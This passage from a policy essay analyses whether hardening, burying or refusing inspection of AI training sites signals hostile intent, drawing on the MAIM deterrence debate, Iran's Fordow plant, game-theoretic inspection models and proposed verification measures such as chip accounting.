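Refusing inspectors is stronger evidence of hostility when fewer peaceful builders would also refuse. Suppose an observer starts with a 30 percent estimate of hostility, and that after sabotage 95 percent of hostile builders and 90 percent of peaceful ones would harden their sites. Suppose also that 90 percent of the hostile builders who harden would refuse inspectors. If 50 percent of the peaceful builders who harden would refuse too, because they fear that inspectors would steal their models, then seeing a builder both harden and refuse raises the estimate only to about 45 percent. If only 10 percent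 of them would refuse, it rises to about 80 percent. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that "ample confirmation" requires inspections that peaceful builders would accept.

### Unclear red lines

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argue that rivals would struggle to agree on what counts as a threat. They point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which is an obvious reason to act. They also expect concealed or underground data centres to make progress harder to see.

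The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, makes a related criticism in *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI argues that the gap between acceptable use and a dangerous breakout might be very short, since a model that writes software well can also help to design better AI. It also considers the proposal circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. The essay adds that such deep uncertainty could make governments more cautious or lead them to assume hostile intent.

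Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, expects misreading to be the main danger. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he quotes an earlier essay in which he and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

A builder could also cross a line without knowing it exists. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM can work only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always someone "who doesn't get the word". An official who has never heard of MAIM might approve a reinforced roof for a data centre as an ordinary precaution, and a rival who took MAIM for granted might see the roof as defiance.

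Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and they note that nobody has taken the grid down. They say states can clarify their limits through talks, and that the first small acts of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, which responds to the worry about a short breakout.

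Vague threats may well discourage a rival from taking risks, as some argue, but they also make it harder to tell why a site was hardened. A builder who doesn't know which projects its rivals would attack can't be sure that its own is safe, so even a builder with modest plans has a reason to protect its site.

### Strategists who recommend hardening

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and he wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to cripple it in a single attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise proposes making American AI more resilient to deter conflict.

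If Washington took this advice, it would harden its data centres to make war less likely. A Chinese analyst who had read Hendrycks and Khoja might see the same construction as preparation for a bid for dominance, especially if Washington also refused inspections.

Hardening also appeals to people who do want to race. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney writes that those who want the United States to race ahead should harden data centres in advance, while those who prefer MAIM should build in remote places and avoid the very highest level of security, so that rivals can see what is going on. A hardened American site would therefore be consistent with either racing or the peaceful aims Mazarr describes.

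Delaney also puts the chance that MAIM will happen at about 25 percent. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then respond with sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then back down rather than risk a world war. These are one analyst's guesses, but if they are roughly right, a builder could reasonably plan either for a world in which rivals threaten its data centres or for one in which they don't.

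### Drones, thieves and old mines

Builders now also have a reason to harden data centres that is unrelated to superintelligence. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones hit data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. According to AWS, as reported in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026), drones directly struck two of its three data-centre zones in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a site in Bahrain. Water used to put out the fires also damaged equipment.

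Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether Iran had aimed at the data centres. Iran's later behaviour suggests that it came to see them as targets. According to the Modern War Institute, an attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai a month later, and Iran then declared eighteen technology companies legitimate military targets, including Microsoft, Google and Meta.

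Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that AWS said in September it could not restart several of the damaged sites. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that the Emirates was considering underground data centres. A rival that saw the Emirates digging could explain it entirely by what happened in March.

A rival could still learn something from the kind of protection. A concrete roof and better air defences make sense against drones. A hall a hundred metres underground would be far more than drones require, so it would suggest that the builder feared a stronger enemy or valued the site more highly than its neighbours did.

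Theft is another worry, because a rival who copies a trained model's files gets much of the benefit of the training run without paying for it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites to protect trained models from the most capable states, with few outside connections, one-way data links, and strict limits on who may enter. These sites would run finished models for national security and emergencies, not train new ones.

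Protection against theft isn't hardening in the strict sense, because it need not make a building harder to bomb, but it can make a site look just as secretive. The RAND design is meant to meet the security level that Delaney says supporters of MAIM should avoid. A builder therefore can't fully protect its model from spies while letting rivals monitor its work by spying, though it might admit inspectors under agreed rules.

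Some companies put data centres underground for ordinary commercial reasons. The Swedish internet company Bahnhof runs one in a former civil defence bunker in Stockholm, and a Norwegian company runs another, cooled with fjord water, in a disused mine at Lefdal. Such sites are weak evidence of how much the owner values the equipment, because someone else had already paid for the excavation.

### Does burial separate builders now?

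All known large training sites are above ground, whether or not their builders are ambitious, so a rival learns nothing about intent from seeing one there. If someone did bury a large site, the burial model from the nuclear cases would need one change to account for lost time.

An enrichment plant that opens three years late can still make a bomb, but a training site delayed that long may be useless to a builder who wants to be first. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured, the largest training runs would grow 125-fold in those three years.

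Let d be the share of a site's value that the builder loses by opening late. As before, V is the site's value, q is the chance that an attacker destroys it on the surface, r is the chance that an attacker destroys it under rock, and c is the extra cost of digging. A surface site is worth (1 − q)V to the builder, and a buried one is worth (1 − r)(1 − d)V − c.

In an example with invented numbers, one builder is racing for dominance, values its site at 100 and would lose 70 percent of that through delay. Another wants reliable computing for hospitals and ministries over several decades, values its site at 30 and would lose 20 percent. Digging costs either of them 2 and cuts the risk of destruction to a quarter.

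| Risk to a surface site (q) | Racing builder: surface, buried | Service builder: surface, buried | Who digs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 96, 28 | 29, 22 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 60, 25 | 18, 20 | Only the service builder |
| 0.9 | 10, 21 | 3, 17 | Both |

If a builder racing for dominance and one that is not racing face the same danger, the racing builder would bury its site only at levels of risk where the other would too. At moderate risk, a buried site would be evidence against a race for dominance, because digging would take too long for a racing builder.

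The result changes if the builder already has suitable tunnels. If both builders lose only 10 percent through delay, the racing builder buries its site once q passes about 0.15 and the service builder once it passes about 0.22, so burial would point to racing only when q is in that narrow range. The result doesn't cover a builder with hostile plans but no need to hurry, such as one that wants to run a finished model for cyberattacks. That builder might bury a small site fairly cheaply.

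MAIM could make burial more revealing if rivals threatened only destabilising projects. The racing builder might then face a risk of 0.9 and the service builder 0.04, so only the racing builder would dig. But rivals could target their threats that accurately only if they already knew which project was which. Otherwise, their threats would lead both builders to dig.

### Undeclared to whom?

Iran had a duty to report Fordow, but no treaty requires states to report AI training sites. The United States and China have published no agreement requiring them to declare such sites to each other.

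Some national and regional rules have required disclosure, but they serve the builder's own authorities. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to tell the Commerce Department about computing clusters above a threshold of 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips, including where they were. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union requires operators of all but small data centres to report their energy use, but it exempts sites used only for defence and civil protection, the sites a rival would most want to know about. Its AI Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission about models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but that rule doesn't cover buildings.

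Failing to declare a site is therefore almost no evidence of hostile intent at present. If nearly every government, peaceful or hostile, declares no sites to its rivals, the likelihood ratio for not declaring is close to 1. Under a working agreement to declare sites, the ratio could be large. For example, it would be 18 if nine in ten hostile builders but only one in twenty peaceful ones broke the agreement. Wildeford and Delaney note that the nuclear treaty drew a clear line of this kind for states without nuclear weapons.

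Actively hiding a large site is stronger evidence than not declaring it. Commercial developers usually need permits, loans, grid connections and customers, so keeping a huge site secret would be costly and unusual. But a military site would be secret whatever its purpose. Cloud companies often withhold the exact addresses of their data centres for security, and companies on Iran's list now have more reason to.

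### An AI project under Beijing?

One writer has already drawn this kind of inference about a real site. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military command centre south-west of Beijing. According to Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*, the site covers about 1,500 acres, and intelligence officers believe it may be a bunker from which Chinese commanders could run a nuclear war.

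Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests another use for the complex in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. He argues that it could hide a data centre for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. The stated military purpose would explain the guards and the digging. The site has plenty of room, and a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. He adds that training works best on one large site.

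Webster acknowledges that his own preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, and he presents the idea as personal opinion. He then says that a government committed to a secret programme would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but officials gave the same explanation for the failure to find weapons in Iraq.

His size comparison also seems to be mistaken. He compares the 1,500 acres near Beijing with a Meta campus of about 92 acres in Richland Parish, Louisiana. But 92 acres is the floor space of the 4 million square feet of buildings Meta announced there, and the site itself covers about 2,250 acres. He appears to have compared the whole Beijing site with only the floor space of the American one. In any case, a site's area shows only how much could fit there, and estimates of China's warheads based on the length of its tunnels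 had the same problem.

Releasing an AI training site's heat into a lake may not hide the site, because satellites can measure the temperature of a lake's surface. A site with 100,000 H100s gives off about 200 megawatts of heat. If all of it went into a lake holding 10 million cubic metres of water (a figure chosen only for scale) and none escaped, the lake would warm by one degree Celsius in about two and a half days. A real lake would lose much of the heat to the air, but the remaining warming could still be a clue.

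Everything visible at the complex would be about as likely if it were only a command bunker, so the underground works and heavy security give an observer no reason to raise their estimate that it hides a secret AI project. The lack of visible power and cooling equipment is a reason to lower the estimate slightly. If an observer starts at 5 percent, and a non-specialist's review would miss a hidden data centre 60 percent of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 3 percent. A new high-voltage line or a large delivery of AI chips would be much better evidence than more digging, though even a data centre there could be for military command.

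### Silo or enrichment plant?

Hendrycks and Khoja liken sabotage under MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which makes the AI site the equivalent of an enrichment plant. Mazarr compares resilient AI infrastructure to the secure retaliatory forces that kept the peace in the Cold War, which makes the site more like a missile silo. He argues that Cold War deterrence worked by making a first strike pointless, whereas MAIM depends on states being ready to strike first.

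A site that trains new models is more like an enrichment plant, and a rival that expects a recursion there has the same reason to attack before the tunnels are finished. A site that runs finished models for air defence or emergency services is more like a missile silo, since protecting it mainly preserves a capability the country already has. An outside observer usually can't tell which kind of site it is.

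AI sites also differ from enrichment plants because a finished model can be copied. Bombing the hall where a developer trained it destroys the chips but not the copies kept elsewhere. Burial can therefore protect a training run in progress, or the chips needed to run a model on a large scale, but a finished model may survive without being buried.

A rival's response to a training site depends as much on who built it as on what it does. Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to an attack on Fordow, but the United States and China both have them. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, and that a missile strike on a data centre would probably be even more dangerous. A rival might therefore be alarmed by a buried training site in either country but not dare to attack it, just as Washington worries about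 China's silos without threatening to bomb them.

That restraint would weaken if the rival came to believe that superintelligence could cancel its nuclear deterrent, because waiting might seem as dangerous as attacking. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could do this, partly because governments can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks. But the risk to the site would depend on what the rival's leaders believed, and they could not judge from the tunnel's depth whether a superintelligence could cancel their deterrent.

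## How can a builder show that a protected site is not hostile?

A tunnel is weak evidence of its builder's plans if a peaceful government in the same danger would have dug it too. The builder can still reassure its rivals by doing something that would be harder for a hostile government to accept, such as reporting the site before construction starts, letting inspectors in, or installing only the equipment that the stated purpose requires.

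### What would each step cost a hostile builder?

Reporting a site early ends any plan to use it in secret and gives rivals years to bomb it before the tunnels are finished. A government planning secret production would lose nearly all of the site's value by reporting it, but one planning a breakout would lose much less, because it is counting on the rock to protect a plant that everyone knows about.

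Inspectors take away a hostile builder's head start if their cameras run all the time, because a government that begins enriching for a bomb will have to finish while others decide whether to attack. Occasional visits are much less useful, as Israel showed at Dimona.

A limit on equipment removes capacity that a hostile builder needs but a peaceful one holds only as a reserve. A hostile builder may still accept a limit that it can reverse in a few weeks, so the time needed to reinstall the equipment matters as much as the amount removed.

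These steps have drawbacks for peaceful builders too. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this makes it harder to reassure a rival than to convince it of one's resolve. Leaders who mean to carry out a threat lose nothing by announcing it, since they won't face the consequences of backing down. But even a peaceful government becomes more exposed to all its enemies when it disarms or opens its plants. Honest governments may therefore send only weak signals, which dishonest ones can copy at little risk. Yoder adds that a rising power has a reason to cooperate at first, whatever its later aims, because early opposition could stop its rise.

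### When does refusing inspectors prove little?

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a builder who may secretly make a bomb and a rival who may attack the site. A builder without a bomb can prove it by opening the site, though opening does the builder some harm. One type of builder would rather open the site than be attacked, while the other would rather be attacked, for instance because opening would make its leader lose face at home. The rival doesn't know which type it faces, but it has an intelligence service that is right with a probability known to both sides.

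In the paper's example, the builder receives a payoff of 1 for keeping a bomb, 0.15 for having no bomb and not being attacked, 0.1 for being attacked without a bomb, and 0 for losing a bomb to an attack. An attack lowers an innocent builder's payoff by 0.05, while opening the site lowers the low-cost type's payoff by 0.015. Nine in ten builders are the high-cost type. The rival receives 1 if there is no bomb and no attack, 0.7 for destroying a bomb, 0.2 for attacking when there is no bomb, and 0 for leaving a bomb alone.

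The table's first column gives the equilibrium when the rival's intelligence is right 80 percent of the time, as in the example. The second applies the paper's formulas to intelligence that is right 90 percent of the time.

| | Right 80% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an innocent builder who refuses suffers an attack | 50% | 9.5% |
| Expected loss from that attack | 0.025 | 0.005 |
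| Does the low-cost type open? | Yes | No |
| Share of refusers who are building a bomb | 82% | 11% |

When a rival has better intelligence, an innocent builder can rely on the rival's spies to find that it isn't hostile, so opening the site to inspection isn't worthwhile. Every builder therefore refuses inspection, and the rival learns nothing about intent from a refusal. Building also becomes rarer, because the spies would probably detect it.

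Even in the first column, the refusal itself adds little evidence of a bomb. The chance was already 74 percent before the builder refused, because most builders in the example would never open their sites.

In the example, when the builder has no bomb and the intelligence service correctly reports this, the rival still attacks 37.5 percent of the time. The rival knows that its service makes mistakes and that most refusers are building bombs, so even after a reassuring report it puts the chance of a bomb at 53 percent.

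A second model, in *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018), replaces the high-cost type with a "provocateur", who would welcome an attack when it has no bomb because the attack would win it sympathy. If other builders open their sites, a refusal identifies a provocateur but doesn't show that it has a bomb. In one example, the rival's intelligence is right 90 percent of the time, but the rival still attacks half of the builders its intelligence clears. Probably few governments want their own sites bombed, so this model seems to fit fewer cases than the first.

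Both models assume that an attack always destroys the bomb and that an open site proves innocence. Neither assumption is safe for a plant under a mountain. If rock halved the harm that an attack does to an innocent builder, the low-cost type would refuse inspectors in the first column too. A buried builder may therefore turn inspectors away simply because it needs them less.

### Inspectors can help an attacker aim

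In the models, the cost of opening is a fixed number. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, trace much of that cost to what a rival can learn from access. An agreement must let the rival see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it would gain enough of a military advantage to prefer breaking the agreement and attacking. If catching cheating requires more access than the builder can safely give, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

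Suppose, with invented numbers, that a raid on a plant would succeed 80 percent of the time if the plant were on the surface and 20 percent if it were under rock. The rival wants inspections with a 70 percent chance of catching a violation, but these would also reveal details of shafts, entrances and power lines that would help it plan a raid. If every ten points of detection chance added five points to a raid's chance of success, a raid on the buried plant would succeed 55 percent of the time, and the builder would lose more than half the protection it gained from burial. With an inspection method that added only one point for every ten, the raid would succeed 27 percent of the time.

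Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

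Jelnov and his co-authors instead think Saddam wanted his own army, Iran and Israel to believe he might have the weapons. The pattern of obstruction fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation better, since a leader who only wanted to keep people guessing could have turned inspectors away from any site. American officials at the time mostly took the refusals as a sign that he had something to hide.

Democracies have this problem too. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed its shortages. Its stocks of some war material had fallen so low that the Admiralty thought Britain's safety depended on other countries not knowing.

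The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around this problem in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could count silos as long as neither side hid them, but these missiles were small and mobile. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The final treaty allowed more limited inspections. At the one missile factory open to continuous monitoring, inspectors used a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

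Coe and Vaynman also expect the problem to be worse when a site sits beside other secrets. A plant like Fordow, on a Revolutionary Guard base, is therefore harder to open to inspectors than a similar plant in an industrial park, even if both make reactor fuel. Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors in 2026 is weaker evidence of hostile intent for the same reason, since its government had just been bombed and expected more attacks.

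### Fordow's conversion

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), combined inspection with a limit on equipment. Khlopkov (2025), in *The JCPOA and the Role of Scientists*, recounts how disagreement over the future of the Fordow plant nearly blocked it. Iran had invested too much in the plant to give it up, while Western governments would not accept enrichment or even research on advanced centrifuges there, because Fordow was harder to bomb than Natanz.

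Fordow could keep some centrifuges spinning without uranium by using them to separate stable (non-radioactive) isotopes, many of which have medical uses. This solution came from Zelenogorsk, a Siberian enrichment plant that has also used centrifuges since 1971 to separate the isotopes of elements other than uranium, such as zinc and xenon.

The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015) reproduces the agreement's preface, in which Iran promised never to seek nuclear weapons. Iran had made much the same promise when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so repeating it required no new concession. The changes at the plant were more substantial.

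| | Fordow before the agreement | Fordow under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | About 3,000 IR-1s, 700 of them enriching | 1,044 IR-1s in one wing |
| Permitted work | Enrichment up to 20 percent | 348 machines for stable isotopes, the other 696 idle |
| Uranium on site | Yes | None for 15 years |
| Removed machines | | About 2,000, stored at Natanz under IAEA monitoring |

The centrifuge numbers come from Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. At 0.8 SWU per machine per year, the 1,044 centrifuges that remained would have needed more than four and a half years to enrich natural uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, compared with nineteen months for the full plant. Iran could use the stored machines only to replace broken ones, according to Middle East Eye's *The Iran nuclear agreement in a nutshell*.

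In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed all nuclear material from Fordow. Khlopkov adds that for the isotope work Iran had chosen two cascades that had never held uranium, and had disconnected them from the pipe that would have supplied uranium. The agency confirmed Iran's compliance at the plant again in 2017, according to NTI.

In July 2019 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Conversion of Fordow* argued that Iran had converted little beyond the isotope cascades and could undoubtedly restore the plant. The agreement would also have let Iran enrich there again after 15 years. A patient government that wanted a bomb might have accepted the delay in return for relief from sanctions.

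Accepting the terms was still some evidence of restraint. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer in 2015 thought there was a 60 percent chance that Iran was hostile, and that nine in ten peaceful governments and six in ten hostile ones would have accepted. Iran's acceptance should then have lowered the observer's estimate to 50 percent.

### What the reversal showed

Iran announced that it would resume enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, as the fourth step in a gradual withdrawal from its commitments. It called this retaliation for the US leaving the agreement and reimposing sanctions. According to a report carried by SpaceWar, Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the parliament's news agency in 2020 that 1,044 centrifuges were enriching there. If his figure was right, Iran had reconnected even the two isotope cascades.

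The critics were right that Iran could easily reverse the conversion. The timing gives less support to their fear that it would, because Iran left the plant idle for eighteen months after Washington withdrew. Once the sanctions returned, even a peaceful government might have taken back its concession.

Iran's later conduct is more troubling. NTI reports that IAEA inspectors on an unannounced visit in February 2023 found an undeclared change to the plant's design, connected with highly enriched uranium. A government that wanted only bargaining power would have little reason to hide such a change, since rivals can't respond to what they don't know about. The discovery also shows the value of unannounced visits.

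Iran then installed eight more cascades of IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow, and the plant became far more dangerous than it had been in 2015. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of August 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024) estimated that Fordow alone could support a breakout within days and, using Iran's stocks of 20 and 60 percent enriched uranium, could produce enough uranium for four weapons in about two weeks.

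Western critics could conclude from this history that limits on a buried plant last only as long as Iran wants them to, and Iranian officials could conclude that giving up enrichment hadn't protected them from sanctions. Both conclusions would confirm existing fears, so a future American offer will have to overcome doubts about Washington's promises as well as Tehran's.

### Which signals could an AI builder send?

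*Decoding Intentions*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies the four kinds of costly signal to AI. None of its three case studies concerns a training site, so the table gives an assessment of how well each of CSET's examples would reassure a rival about such a site.

| Kind of signal | CSET's examples | Would a hostile builder find it dearer? | What would it expose? |
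|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Policy statements, public promises to test models | Only if somebody would punish a broken promise | Very little |
| Sunk cost | Registering algorithms, building test facilities | Hardly | Possibly some technical details |
| Installment cost | Tools that account for the use of chips in data centres | Yes, if its plans need many chips | How much computing the site does |
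| Reducible cost | Research to make models easier to interpret | No, since any builder can use the results | Very little |

Promises are probably the weakest of these. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking an assurance than for abandoning a threat, and sometimes not at all.

Accounting for chips looks more useful, because a builder racing for dominance needs many of them. A rival could learn how much computing a site had done without seeing the model, much as the missile sensor revealed only one fact. Electricity meters would be a cruder check but would reveal even less.

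A limit on the fast connections that chips need to train a large model together would be the AI equivalent of disconnecting Fordow's uranium pipe. A government that buries a site to serve hospitals and ministries could offer to leave out these connections between groups of chips and let inspectors seal the cabling. A builder who only wants to provide such services would give up little, and the site would be nearly useless for training a leading model. The builder could still run a finished model for cyberattacks or do small amounts of further training.

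Existing proposals differ in how much access they would require. A rule that governments declare their largest data centres to each other, like President Biden's reporting order for American companies, would reveal each site's location and capacity. Satellites already show much of that for sites on the surface. Declaring a buried site would reveal more, since its builder may have paid to put it underground partly to make its cooling equipment and power supply hard to locate.

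The proposed treaty banning further training above 10^23 operations is much harder to check without exposing secrets. On an electricity meter, four hours of such training on 10,000 H100 chips would look the same as a busy afternoon of customers' requests. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing, which could reveal how the developer trains its models. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the wider difficulty governments face in trying to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

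Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a site and report only whether its owner was complying. For AI, both governments would have to believe that the inspectors wouldn't leak a model worth billions of dollars.

Declaring large sites and accounting for their chips therefore seem the best first steps. The United States and China have published no agreement to do either, but they could negotiate one in the AI dialogue they announced in September 2026. A Chinese negotiator would have reason to ask how long an American commitment would last. President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order within fifteen months of its signing, and in 2018 he took the United States out of the agreement under which Iran had removed all uranium from Fordow.
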